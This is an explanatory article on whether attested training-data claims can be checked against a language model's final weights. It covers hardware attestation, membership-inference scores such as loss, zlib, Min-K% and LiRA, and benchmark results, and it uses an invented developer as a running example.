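# Checking claims about a language model's training data against its final weights

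## What an attested training record claims, and why check it against the weights

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that a developer sets by training the model on a body of text. Outsiders usually have to trust the developer about which text was used. One proposed remedy is attestation, in which trusted hardware in the training computers signs a statement about the code they loaded, and that code may add an account of the data it processed. The account can be wrong even if the signature is genuine, so it matters whether someone who has the finished weights could test the account against them.

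### From data to weights

Training usually begins with random weights. The training program cuts the corpus into tokens (words or fragments of words), takes a batch of documents, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and measures how far off the predictions were. It then works out which way to nudge each weight to shrink the error, nudges them all slightly, and moves on to the next batch. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, a proposal for certifying training runs, write one such step as

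$$(\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) = f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the weights before the step, $d_i$ for the batch of data, $s_i$ for the running notes that the update rule keeps (averages of its recent nudges, for instance) and $f$ for the update rule itself. A training run is this step repeated many thousands of times. One full trip through the corpus is a pass, and a copy of the weights that the developer saves partway is a checkpoint.

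The final weights contain no list of the documents used in training. Each batch changes many weights slightly, and later batches change them again, so any trace one document leaves is spread across the model and partly overwritten.

Training a model again and comparing the weights is rarely a workable way to check a developer's account of its training. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons: retraining costs about as much as the original run, and it may produce different weights because training on real hardware is not perfectly repeatable. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that a government auditor who checked models this way would need as much computing power as every AI developer combined. People therefore rely on the developer's reputation. For example, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes how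 the company filtered personal information out of the training data, but *VerifiableFL* points out that readers cannot verify such a description.

### What the hardware signs

Attestation relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. A file always gives the same hash, changing even one character changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash.

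Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe the attestation system built into AMD's server processors. When a virtual machine launches, a small separate processor on the chip hashes the machine's initial contents to produce a measurement. It then signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that traces back to fuses AMD set when it made the chip. A remote checker verifies the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurement with the hash of the code it expected. "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct," they write, so the hardware will also sign a report for a program with a hidden back door.

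A launch measurement alone reveals little about training data. As Guo and colleagues note, it typically leaves out the datasets because they may not be available yet when the machine starts. The attested record covers the data only if the measured code also hashes what it reads and writes and has the hardware sign those hashes. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) describe an early demonstration they built for the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security, using a security chip found on most server motherboards. It covered only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

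Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) came closer to a full training record in *PAL\*M*. They trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, on a collection of books, inside a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 attached. The signed evidence contained hashes of the training data, the settings, the model's architecture, its tokenizer (the part that cuts text into tokens) and the resulting weights. Training took 425 minutes instead of 401 when the program hashed each record as it fetched it from disk. When the whole dataset fitted into protected memory, the program could hash it once on loading, which added a few seconds.

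Their method produces the same hash for data fetched from disk whatever order the program reads the records in, so the hash can't confirm the order, which matters for some of the tests on weights. An auditor who wants to know the order needs something more, such as the random seed that produced the shuffle. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists seeds and sampling policies among the things a training claim could record, along with code versions, start and end times, and the hash of the output.

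This kind of attestation is not yet ready for training runs at a leading lab. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this use of trusted hardware on AI chips as still requiring research and development. Liu and Sharma have tested their system on training runs of up to 2 billion weights, but it relies on obfuscated software for attestation, and its assurance also depends on replaying a sample of the recorded steps.

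### An invented developer and its four claims

Suppose a developer called Fernhill releases the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model with an attested training record. According to the record, Fernhill started from random weights drawn with a stated seed, then made one pass over a declared corpus of 400 million documents (about 300 billion tokens), shuffled with a second stated seed, and trained on nothing else. The record lists hashes of the training code, each document and the final weights. Much of the corpus is public web text, so an outsider can download a page and check whether its hash is listed.

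That one record bundles together four claims, which can fail separately.

| Claim | What Fernhill asserts | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It trained on the declared documents | It skipped some of them |
| Exclusion | It did not train on a certain named text, say a newspaper's archive | It trained on the archive |
| Completeness | It trained on nothing outside the declared corpus | It trained on any undeclared text at all |
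| Origin | The released weights came out of the recorded run | A different run produced them |

Guo and colleagues mention developers who want to show a regulator that they used no copyrighted or personal data (an exclusion claim) and others who want credit for training on under-represented languages (an inclusion claim).

Completeness is the most demanding of the four claims. If the list is complete, every text missing from it was excluded from training, whereas even a thousand successful exclusion checks could miss a text nobody thought to check. Confirming inclusion doesn't help much either, because a model can show every expected trace of the declared corpus and still have trained on something extra. Liu and Sharma raise this objection to methods that look for traces of the declared data.

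The hashes can only show whether two files are identical. If the newspaper hashes an article and doesn't find the result on Fernhill's list, the list could still include a copy with a different headline or an extra space, because that copy would have a different hash. Anyone can also hash the released weights and compare the result with the record. A match shows that this is the file the record names, but it doesn't show that the recorded steps produced the file, which is the origin claim.

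### How a validly signed record can be wrong

Some failures happen during the run, after the hardware has taken its measurement. Guo and colleagues study federated learning, in which many data holders train one model together, and give the example of a participant who skips the data-cleaning step in a single round. The launch evidence would look the same whether or not the participant skipped it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, describe a similar problem in systems that do hash inputs and outputs. Those hashes are still tied to a snapshot of the code at launch, and an attacker who exploits a bug in a common machine-learning library could swap the weights after the program has hashed them. Their remedy monitors every write to memory, but they tested it on small classifiers answering requests, which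 is very different from training a language model.

Other failures don't require a break-in. A hash identifies a string of bytes, but not what the bytes mean. If Fernhill labels a file "encyclopedia articles" and fills it with the answers to a well-known exam for language models, the hash will still match the file even though the label is false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes harder cases, in which the real training data is encoded inside harmless-looking input, or the program generates new data internally so that it never appears as an input.

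A training record may also miss training done outside the recorded run. Choi and colleagues point out that a developer could easily train a model in secret, then declare the finished weights to be the starting point of a new run. Fernhill's record seems to rule this out, since its code draws the starting weights from a stated seed. But Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that overwrites the weights with values computed beforehand and hidden in the data. The hardware would measure that code correctly, but only someone who read it, or who had a good reason to trust whoever did, would know what it does. Records of one run also cannot rule out a second run on other machines, so Baker and colleagues treat checking the declared uses of computing power and ruling out undeclared ones as separate tasks.

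A checker who has the weights file can more easily detect training done after the recorded run, because any further training changes the weights and therefore the hash. Customers who can only use a model over the internet have no file to hash. Aguirre and Millet observe that a provider could have one model certified and deploy another.

All of this assumes that the hardware is secure. According to Asad and colleagues, a checker must also trust whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically, and Fernhill may house its own machine. People with physical access have broken trusted hardware. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges one such attack and announces that AMD plans no mitigation for it.

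### What makes a check independent

A check is independent if it does not rely on the part of the record that may have failed. The same check can therefore be independent for one kind of failure but not for another.

If someone steals Fernhill's signing key, verifying the signature a second time is worthless, but a test that looks for traces of the declared documents in the released weights is unaffected because it doesn't use the signature. The same test can be useless if Fernhill trained on texts it says it left out. Many tests compare the model's behaviour on declared documents with its behaviour on a held-out set, meaning texts from the same source that stayed out of training. If Fernhill supplies the held-out set, the test relies on Fernhill's claim that it didn't train on those texts, which is the claim in dispute.

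Baker and colleagues build on a similar idea, modeled on arms control. They propose six "largely independent" layers for verifying AI agreements, from features inside the chips to interviews with staff, so that a flaw in one layer doesn't undermine the others. A test on the final weights could serve as another layer. It needs less from the developer than a test on saved checkpoints or a replay of recorded steps, which both require intermediate files that the developer kept and handed over. It still needs the right weights, as well as texts whose status the checker knows from a source other than the suspect record.

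### Loss, error rates and p-values

Nearly all these tests begin with loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If a model gives the tokens of a three-token phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is the loss on the phrase. Training lowers the loss on texts in the corpus, so an unusually low loss can be a sign that the model trained on a text. It can also mean that the text is easy to predict, as a nursery rhyme or a standard software licence is for almost any model.

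Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour or weights whether a given text was in its training data. Texts that were in the data are members, and the rest are non-members. If three members have losses of 1.8, 2.3 and 2.9, and three non-members have losses of 2.1, 2.6 and 3.0, the member has the lower loss in six of the nine possible pairs of a member and a non-member. A test that treats lower loss as a sign of membership therefore has an AUC (area under the curve) of 6/9, or about 0.67. The AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

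To get from a ranking to an accusation, the checker must choose a cut-off, such as calling every text with a loss below 2.2 a member. In the example, this cut-off catches one of the three members and mislabels one of the three non-members. The false positive rate, the share of non-members that the test calls members, is one in three.

Even a low false positive rate can make most accusations wrong when members are rare. Suppose the newspaper checks 10,000 articles, of which Fernhill secretly used 10, with a test that catches half the members at a false positive rate of 1%. It can expect to flag about 105 articles, about 100 of them wrongly. The test's AUC might still look respectable, so it should be read alongside the false positive rate.

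When a checker pools many observations into one result, the p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if the data in question had no influence on the model. Suppose someone tossed a coin for each of ten pairs of similar passages to decide which passage went into the corpus, and the finished model has the lower loss on the chosen passage in nine of the ten. Without any influence, the chosen passage in each pair would have a 50% chance of having the lower loss, so the probability of nine or more successes would be 11/1024, or about 0.011. This calculation requires the passages to have been chosen at random. If the developer had picked them by hand, perhaps favouring cleaner prose, the chosen passages might have had lower losses in any model, and the p-value would be meaningless.

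A large p-value is poor evidence that the passages were left out of the training data, even though a small one is evidence that they were included. For example, six successes out of ten give a p-value of 0.38. A model that never saw the passages could produce that result, but so could one that saw each passage once among 400 million other documents and learned too little from them for a test of ten pairs to detect.

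### What the checker can reach

A checker's access to the model determines which of these numbers they can compute. A checker who gets only text output can prompt the model with the start of a passage and see whether it reproduces the rest. One who also gets token probabilities can compute the loss. With the full weights, the checker can compute the loss on any text without asking permission, inspect the model's internal workings, hash the file, and train modified copies. Checkpoints show how the model changed between one stretch of the training run and the next.

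Auditors often describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they define these terms differently, so it is safer to name the materials themselves, such as weights or training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) both classify token probabilities as grey-box access and weights as white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey-box for access to a deployed system's logs and prompts, and white-box for access to the training data, checkpoints and weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead puts training data in a fourth category, "outside-the-box".

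Fernhill has published its final weights and its training record but has kept its checkpoints private. An outsider can download a web page, confirm that its hash is in the record, and measure how well the final model predicts the page. Without the checkpoints, the outsider cannot measure how well the model predicted the page just before and just after training on it.

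## Testing single documents: from the Pile experiments to OLMo-Detect

An outsider can run Fernhill's model on a downloaded web page and compute the loss, but a low loss may only mean that the page is easy to predict. Most tests for single documents therefore try to correct the loss for how predictable the text would be even if the model had not trained on it. Researchers call these tests "attacks", even when an auditor runs them, because they began as a way to expose private data in models.

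### Three scores for one sentence

Take an invented sentence, "The harbour clock in Lindmoor stopped at ten past four". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives the words these probabilities:

| | The | harbour | clock | in | Lindmoor | stopped | at | ten | past | four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
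| Loss | 1.61 | 4.61 | 3.00 | 1.39 | 7.60 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 1.61 |

The simplest score is the average loss. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{Loss}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ after reading the tokens before it. The ten losses here add up to about 26, so the score is 2.60.

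Another score divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common piece of compression software:

$$\text{Zlib}(x) = \frac{\text{Loss}(x)}{\text{compressed size of } x}$$

The sentence compresses to about 60 bytes (text this short hardly shrinks), so dividing its loss of 2.60 by 60 gives a score of 0.043. A line of the same length that only repeats "ha" compresses to about 13 bytes, so its loss would have to be as low as 0.56 for the same score. Dividing by the compressed size keeps repetitive text from looking like training data merely because it is easy to predict.

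Min-K% uses only the tokens that the model found least likely:

$$\text{Min-}K\%(x) = -\frac{1}{|I_K|}\sum_{t \in I_K} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $I_K$ is the set of the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. With K set to 20, these are "Lindmoor" and "harbour", and their average loss is 6.10. The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model did not expect, and that training on the text would have made some of them less surprising.

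For all three scores, lower values point towards membership. Suppose that training on this sentence had raised the probability of "Lindmoor" from 0.0005 to 0.05. The average loss would fall from 2.60 to 2.14, and Min-20% from 6.10 to 3.80. But a different article about the same clock could have raised the probability of "Lindmoor" just as much, and none of the three scores can be used to determine which text the model was trained on. Other attacks compare the loss with the loss on slightly altered copies of the text, or with the loss of a second "reference" model, but they have the same problem.

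### Pythia and the Pile

To test how well a score works, researchers need texts that they know were or were not in the training data. The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, is officially split into a training part and a test part, and the developers of the open Pythia models used only the training part. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) took members from the training part and non-members from the test part, and cut each text to at most 200 words. They then ran five attacks on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights.

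The attacks barely beat guessing. On the Pile as a whole, with the largest model, the AUC was 0.513 for loss, 0.515 for zlib and 0.521 for Min-K%. The best of the five attacks, which used a reference model, reached 0.558. No attack got above 0.6 on any source except GitHub, a site for sharing computer code. (These figures are for Pythia models whose developers had first removed duplicate documents from the Pile. Duplicates make members somewhat easier to detect.)

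Duan and colleagues attribute this partly to the amount of training data, most of which a model sees about once. They tested checkpoints from across Pythia's training, each time taking members from the 100 steps before the checkpoint. The AUC started near 0.5, rose sharply within a few thousand steps, and then gradually fell as the model saw more text. They suspect that the model overfits early, when it has seen little data relative to its number of weights. In another family of models, trained for several passes over the same data, the AUC rose with each additional pass. Fernhill's model was trained in a single pass over 400 million documents, and these attacks do worst under those conditions.

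They also blame non-members that are near-copies of training text. For each non-member, they measured the share of its seven-word sequences that also appear in the training data. Then they repeated the attacks using only non-members for which that share was at most 20%.

| Source | Average share of a non-member's seven-word runs found in the training data | AUC of Min-K% | AUC of Min-K% with low-overlap non-members only |
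|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.5% | 0.517 | 0.644 |
| arXiv papers | 39.3% | 0.530 | 0.734 |
| PubMed Central papers | 41.0% | 0.512 | 0.792 |
| GitHub | 76.9% | 0.683 | 0.890 |

The jump in the last column comes from keeping only the non-members that look least like the training data. Duan and colleagues warn against filtering benchmarks this way, because it makes non-members easy to spot for reasons unrelated to whether the model saw them. Overlap can't fully explain the differences in AUC, since GitHub has both the highest overlap and the highest AUC of the four sources.

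Near-copies make exclusion claims harder to check. Many newspapers print the same agency report with small changes. If Fernhill left out one newspaper's copy but trained on another's, its model could still have a low loss on the excluded copy, and the first newspaper might wrongly conclude that Fernhill had used its archive.

### Tests that measured dates

Single-document tests are weak, and earlier studies reported AUCs above 0.7 largely because of how researchers chose the non-members. WikiMIA, a widely used dataset released with Min-K% in 2023, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. No model from the years in between can have trained on the later pages. But those pages also mention new people and topics, which an older model would predict badly in any case.

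Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect by pairing Wikipedia articles from the Pile with articles written in August 2023 or later. They kept the largest Pythia model and the attacks unchanged, but the AUC rose from 0.516 to 0.680 for plain loss and from 0.579 to 0.796 for the reference-model attack.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) shows the problem more clearly with a swap test. Maini and colleagues kept the recent Wikipedia pages from WikiMIA but replaced the old ones with Wikipedia texts from the Pile's validation set, which Pythia had never trained on. Neither group now contained any members, so a working membership test should have scored about 0.5. Min-K% scored about 0.7, roughly what it had scored on WikiMIA itself. When the comparison was between real members and non-members from the same Wikipedia snapshot, Min-K% scored only about 0.5.

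Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, guessed membership without using the language model. One of their "blind" classifiers uses only the words a text contains. They trained it on 80% of a dataset, with members and non-members labelled, and tested it on the rest. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members, while the best published attack, which did use a language model, identified 43.2%. Checking only whether a text mentions any date from 2023 or later identified 52.3%.

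Simple classifiers of this kind beat the best published attack on all eight datasets that Das and colleagues examined, including some whose creators had tried to make the two groups alike. One dataset consists of old books from Project Gutenberg, with members and non-members from the same range of publication years. However, the site had changed the standard text at the front of its books between the two batches. A link that had ended in ".htm", for example, now ended in ".html". Using details like this, a blind classifier caught 55.1% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%, against 18.8% for the best attack. Another dataset compares research papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. Even with dates this close, the classifier did slightly better than the best attack, at 2.7% against 2.5%.

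If a blind classifier matches or beats the attacks without using the model, the dataset can't show whether the attacks get any information from the model.

An outsider checking Fernhill can be sure, without relying on the record, that Fernhill didn't train on text written after the run ended, but such text differs by date from the declared corpus. Text from the same period makes a fairer comparison, though for most published text the outsider has only Fernhill's word that Fernhill didn't train on it.

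### OLMo-Detect

The dilemma disappears when a developer publishes everything it trained on, as the developers of the OLMo 2 models did. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses that data to build a benchmark with carefully matched members and non-members. It covers nine kinds of data from three stages of training: pre-training on a huge amount of text, mid-training on a smaller and better selection, and post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions.

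OLMo-Detect draws its non-members from the same sources as the training data, using official held-out sets or material that OLMo 2's developers had left over. Where the developers had kept only text above a quality threshold, the non-members come from just below the threshold and the members from just above it. Any non-member was discarded if 20% or more of its 13-token runs occur in the training data. A search procedure then picked an equal number of members with nearly the same total length, similar word frequencies and, where the dates were known, similar dates. A blind classifier like the one Das and colleagues used had an AUC within 0.02 of 0.5 on every kind of data.

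Shi and colleagues ran 18 attacks on four models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, tied for the best average AUC, 0.68, with a far more elaborate method that learns from texts already known to be in or out of the training data. Min-K% averaged 0.66 and plain loss 0.65, while the 15 attacks that need no labelled examples averaged 0.58. The elaborate method dropped to 0.61 when it was trained on eight kinds of data and tested on the ninth, so a checker who tunes a test on encyclopedia articles can't assume that it will work on news.

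Larger models were easier to test, though the improvement slowed above 13 billion weights. The average AUC of the attacks that need no labelled examples rose from 0.56 at 1 billion weights to 0.58 at 7 billion, 0.60 at 13 billion and 0.61 at 32 billion.

The stage of training seemed to matter more. For zlib, the AUC was 0.59 on pre-training data, 0.78 on mid-training data and 0.67 on post-training data. One might guess that models remember what they saw later in training, but the breakdown by type of data suggests otherwise. These are averages over the attacks with an overall AUC of at least 0.60:

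| Data | Stage | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Pre-training | 0.50 |
| Web pages about mathematics | Pre-training | 0.57 |
| General web pages | Pre-training | 0.62 |
| Mathematics questions from an online forum | Mid-training | 0.61 |
| GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems | Mid-training | 0.88 |
| Conversations with chatbots | Post-training | 0.62 |
| GSM8K in a step-by-step format | Post-training | 0.90 |
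| MATH, another problem set, in a step-by-step format | Post-training | 0.74 |

Purpose-built sets of mathematics problems stand out in every stage where they appear. When Shi and colleagues removed the three sets, the gap between the easiest and hardest stages shrank from 0.17 to 0.06.

#### Why curated mathematics is easier to detect

The MATH problems in the benchmark were easier to detect than the general web pages, but neither their subject nor repetition explains this. Mathematical web pages and forum questions are about as hard to detect as other text, and the MATH problems occurred only 1.5 times each in the training data on average, compared with nine times for the general web pages.

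The rigid format of GSM8K problems may be part of the explanation, though the experiments don't establish this. Web pages vary so much in predictability that the variation can hide the small drop in loss that comes from training. GSM8K problems are much more alike, so a model probably predicts their common wording about equally well in members and non-members. A drop in loss on the names, numbers and answers of one problem would then be easier to see.

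ReCaLL's failure on GSM8K shows how strongly a text's format can affect an attack. ReCaLL puts non-members before the text being tested, on the theory that they will disrupt the model's predictions more if the text is a member. On GSM8K its AUC was 0.10, far worse than guessing, because the added problems served as worked examples and improved the predictions on members. GSM8K also appears in both mid-training and post-training, so a model may have been trained on two versions of the same problem, which a count of exact copies could miss.

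In the case described earlier, Fernhill hides the answers to a well-known exam in a file labelled "encyclopedia articles". A single-document test has a decent chance of exposing the false label if the exam resembles GSM8K and the checker has comparable problems that Fernhill could not have used. On models of about Fernhill's size, zlib reached an AUC of 0.89 on GSM8K for OLMo 2 and 0.98 for its successor, OLMo 3. A newspaper testing for its ordinary articles would probably get results closer to those for web pages.

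#### What happens when the sets don't match

Shi and colleagues also built a mismatched version for seven of the nine kinds of data. They kept the non-members and replaced the matched members with random ones, controlling only for their number and length. The AUC of every attack they tried changed significantly on at least three of the seven, and the largest change was 0.42.

The changes went in both directions. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of plain loss rose by 0.29 and zlib's fell by 0.31. A mismatch can therefore hide a real trace of training as well as produce a false one, so a checker can't correct for it just by being more suspicious of positive results.

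Even the matched version of OLMo-Detect may overstate how well the attacks work, because its filter removes non-members that share many 13-token runs with the training data. Duan and colleagues found that a similar filter raised AUCs substantially. Matching the word frequencies removes some of the resulting difference, but members may still contain stock passages that recur across the corpus, while the filter has removed non-members with many such passages. A blind classifier that ignores word order could easily miss this difference. On unfiltered documents, the best average might well be lower than 0.68.

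### Three newer scores

Researchers kept proposing new scores in 2026, often reporting higher figures than OLMo-Detect's 0.68. Most of the high figures come from sets split by date.

*Gap-K%* (Kwak and Kim, 2026) measures how far the probability of each actual token falls below that of the token the model rated most likely there. It averages these gaps over short stretches of text and, like Min-K%, keeps only the worst stretches, those with the largest average gaps. On WikiMIA its average AUC was 0.77 to 0.78, depending on text length. On MIMIR, the benchmark that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile's training and test sets, it scored 0.74 on GitHub with the largest Pythia model, but only 0.59 on Wikipedia and 0.52 on general web pages.

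Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, correct the loss for how unsure the model was. For each token they compute

$$\text{loss} - 0.5 \times \text{entropy}$$

where entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens. They average the result over the first appearance of each token in the text. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If all the remaining probability is on a single alternative, the entropy is also 0.69 and the corrected value is 0.35. If the rest is spread evenly over 1,000 alternatives, the entropy is 4.15 and the corrected value is −1.38. Lower values again point towards membership, so the same loss counts for more when the model had many plausible alternatives.

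On WikiMIA this score averaged 0.696, about five points better than plain loss. On MIMIR it averaged 0.600, and the lead over plain loss shrank to about one point. (The MIMIR figures from the two papers aren't comparable with each other. For the largest Pythia model on GitHub, Ke and colleagues report an AUC of 0.831 for plain loss, whereas Kwak and Kim report 0.710.)

The third score needs only text output, so it would suit a customer who can't see token probabilities. In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, Yi and Li (2026) repeatedly prompt the model for the next word and measure how close its answers are in meaning to the real one. They report average AUCs of 0.72 to 0.73 on WikiMIA. For newer models they built a fresh dataset, but its members date from 2015 and 2016 and its non-members from 2025, so the two groups still differ in date. On the version of MIMIR that keeps only non-members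 with little seven-word overlap, their score averaged about 0.70, and plain loss did slightly better. These tests don't show how well the method would work on closely matched texts.

The newspaper from the previous section checks 10,000 articles, of which Fernhill secretly used 10. On general web pages, with the largest Pythia model, the score of Ke and colleagues catches 10.4% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. At those rates, the newspaper would correctly flag about one of the 10 articles and wrongly flag about 500 others. Pooling weak scores over the whole archive is a different and more promising kind of test.

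### When a reworded text counts as a member

So far, "member" has meant a text that appears word for word in the training data. Suppose Fernhill trained on the sentence "At ten past four, the clock at Lindmoor harbour broke down", and the newspaper tests its own version, "The harbour clock in Lindmoor stopped at ten past four". The newspaper's sentence matches no hash in Fernhill's record, so it counts as a non-member. The newspaper would probably still feel that Fernhill had used its reporting.

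Duan and colleagues altered members of the Pile and tested the altered copies to see how the scores treat such cases. First they replaced tokens with random ones. Even with a cut-off loose enough to flag 10% of genuine non-members, loss flagged none of the altered members, including those with just one token replaced. A random token in the middle of a sentence is so improbable that it raises the loss by more than training on the rest of the text lowered it.

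More natural changes did less damage, but the damage was still large. When 5% of the tokens were replaced with others of similar meaning, the loss test flagged 2.5% of the altered arXiv papers and 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia articles at the same cut-off. A reference-model attack flagged 4.0% and 8.2%. All four rates are below the 10% rate for texts the model had never seen, so lightly edited members looked less like training data than real non-members did.

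Kwak and Kim got more encouraging results with a program that paraphrases heavily, changing both the wording and the order. On paraphrased WikiMIA texts, their score still had an AUC of 0.67, down from 0.75. But a paraphrased page about a 2016 event still differs in date from a page about a 2023 event, and that difference may account for much of the remaining 0.67.

This weakens the case for using a single-document test to support an exclusion claim. If Fernhill had run the newspaper's archive through a paraphrasing program before training, the original articles would be missing from the list of hashes, and the model's loss on them might look ordinary. The newspaper could just as easily be wrong to conclude that Fernhill used its article. The model might have been trained on a rival's independent report about the Lindmoor clock, which would also lower the loss on the newspaper's sentence.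 The two sides would first have to agree on whether "used" means an exact copy, a close copy or the same information, because a low loss is compatible with all three.

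## The strongest single-document test, run with 4,000 reference models

The newspaper's tests on single articles may be failing because scores like zlib and Min-K% are too crude to detect what training on an article does to a model, or because the training leaves too little in the weights for any test to find. A better test could help only in the first case.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these explanations apart in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. They trained more than 4,000 language models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, to see how well the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) could do. LiRA is one of the strongest known tests, but it needs so much computing that researchers had only run it on small models and datasets.

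### How the attack works

Zlib estimates how predictable a text is from its compressed size. LiRA measures this directly, using reference models that the checker trains with and without the text. Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced the method, which has four steps for a text $x$:

1. Train many reference models in the same way as the target model, putting $x$ in the training data of about half of them.
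2. Compute the loss on $x$ in each reference model.
3. Fit a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the losses from the models that trained on $x$, and another to the losses from the models that didn't.
4. Compute the target model's loss on $x$, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that loss by the height of the "out" curve.

The result is the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(\ell)}{p_{\text{out}}(\ell)}$$

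where $\ell$ is the target's loss on $x$. A ratio above 1 points towards membership.

The target model had a loss of 2.60 on the sentence about the Lindmoor clock. Suppose the reference models that trained on the sentence have an average loss of 2.63, the others have an average of 2.70, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.10. At 2.60 the "in" curve has a height of 3.81 and the "out" curve 2.42, so the ratio is about 1.6. If the newspaper had put the probability that Fernhill used the sentence at 50%, it should now put it at 61%. A nursery rhyme would have a much lower loss, but its loss would be low in every reference model, so its ratio would be close to 1.

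The method is based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Among all tests with a given false positive rate, the one that sets a cut-off on the likelihood ratio catches the most members. Applying the lemma to the whole model would require the probability that training produces one particular set of a billion weights, which nobody can calculate. LiRA instead uses one number, the loss on $x$. It assumes that this loss follows one bell curve for models trained on $x$ and another for models that weren't, so it only has to estimate two averages and two spreads. LiRA is a very good test, but because of these simplifications the lemma doesn't guarantee that it is the best one.

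### Results on models trained in the usual way

Hayes and colleagues used C4, a public collection of text from web pages. For each experiment they fixed a pool of up to about 100 million texts and trained each model on its own random half. Each text was therefore in the training data of about half the models, so they could use the same models to test every text. The random split also prevents the problem with WikiMIA, because members and non-members can't differ systematically in date or source.

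Most attacks used 128 reference models, about 64 trained with each text and 64 without it. More models would hardly have helped, since going from 256 to 512 raised the AUC by only 0.2% for a target with 140 million weights.

Each model made one pass over its data, with 20 training tokens per weight. This is the "Chinchilla" ratio, named after a study of how to get the best model from a fixed computing budget.

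| Weights in the model | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than guessing at every model size but always scored below 0.70. The attacks that Duan and colleagues ran on Pythia mostly scored between 0.51 and 0.56 on the Pile as a whole, so some of the earlier failures were probably due to crude tests. The comparison is loose because the models and data were different.

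Hayes and colleagues had expected detection to stay about level across the table, because the amount of data grows in proportion to the model. They suggest that the ups and downs may come from small differences between training runs. In another experiment, a model with 140 million weights had an AUC of 0.573 after one pass over a dataset of the same size, compared with 0.678 in the table. They attribute the gap to chance and a different learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights). With that much variation at a single size, the low figure for the largest model is weak evidence that a model as big as Fernhill's would be harder to test. When they kept the dataset at about 8.3 million texts and changed only the size of the model, larger models were consistently easier to test.

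A better test than LiRA may exist. When Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, instead of on loss, the AUC for the 140-million-weight model fell from 0.678 to 0.576. If the choice of measurement can matter that much, an untried measurement could do better than loss. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that tests that see only a model's outputs do nearly as well as tests that examine its weights, because the final loss is the best single predictor of membership. That paper is about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, so the conclusion may not carry over to language models.

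### When the trace is larger

Hayes and colleagues also trained models in ways that should leave a larger trace. For models with 44 million weights, one pass over the full dataset gave an AUC of 0.620. Two passes over half the data, which kept the total number of training tokens the same, gave 0.744.

LiRA scored much higher when models trained on the same texts repeatedly. For a model with 140 million weights trained on about 7 million texts, LiRA's score rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. For a model of the same size trained on about 500,000 texts, the score rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and it was almost perfect after thirteen. These results show that LiRA can detect a substantial trace in a language model, so its mediocre scores after a single pass suggest that the trace is small.

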